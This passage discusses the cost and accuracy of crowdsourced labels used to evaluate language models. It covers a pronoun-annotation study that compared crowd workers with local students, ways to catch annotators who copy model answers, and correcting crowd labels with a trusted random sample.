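Random clicks from inattentive workers weaken the correlation instead of inflating it. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowd workers to decide whether "they" was singular or plural in a sentence, and had to discard the work of 23. This raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 labels. They were 80.8 percent accurate, compared with 68.5 percent for the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

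Questions with obvious answers can catch annotators who click at random, but those who copy a language model's answers would pass. A better test for copying would include pairs on which trusted annotators agree but the available language models usually choose wrongly.

A developer who doubts the crowd can also treat its labels as the cheap, possibly biased ones and correct them by having trusted annotators label a random sample. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies here too, so if the crowd is no more accurate than the model being judged, the crowd's labels can at most double the value of the trusted ones. At the prices in the pronoun study, where a usable crowd label cost more than a student's, hiring only the students would be cheaper.
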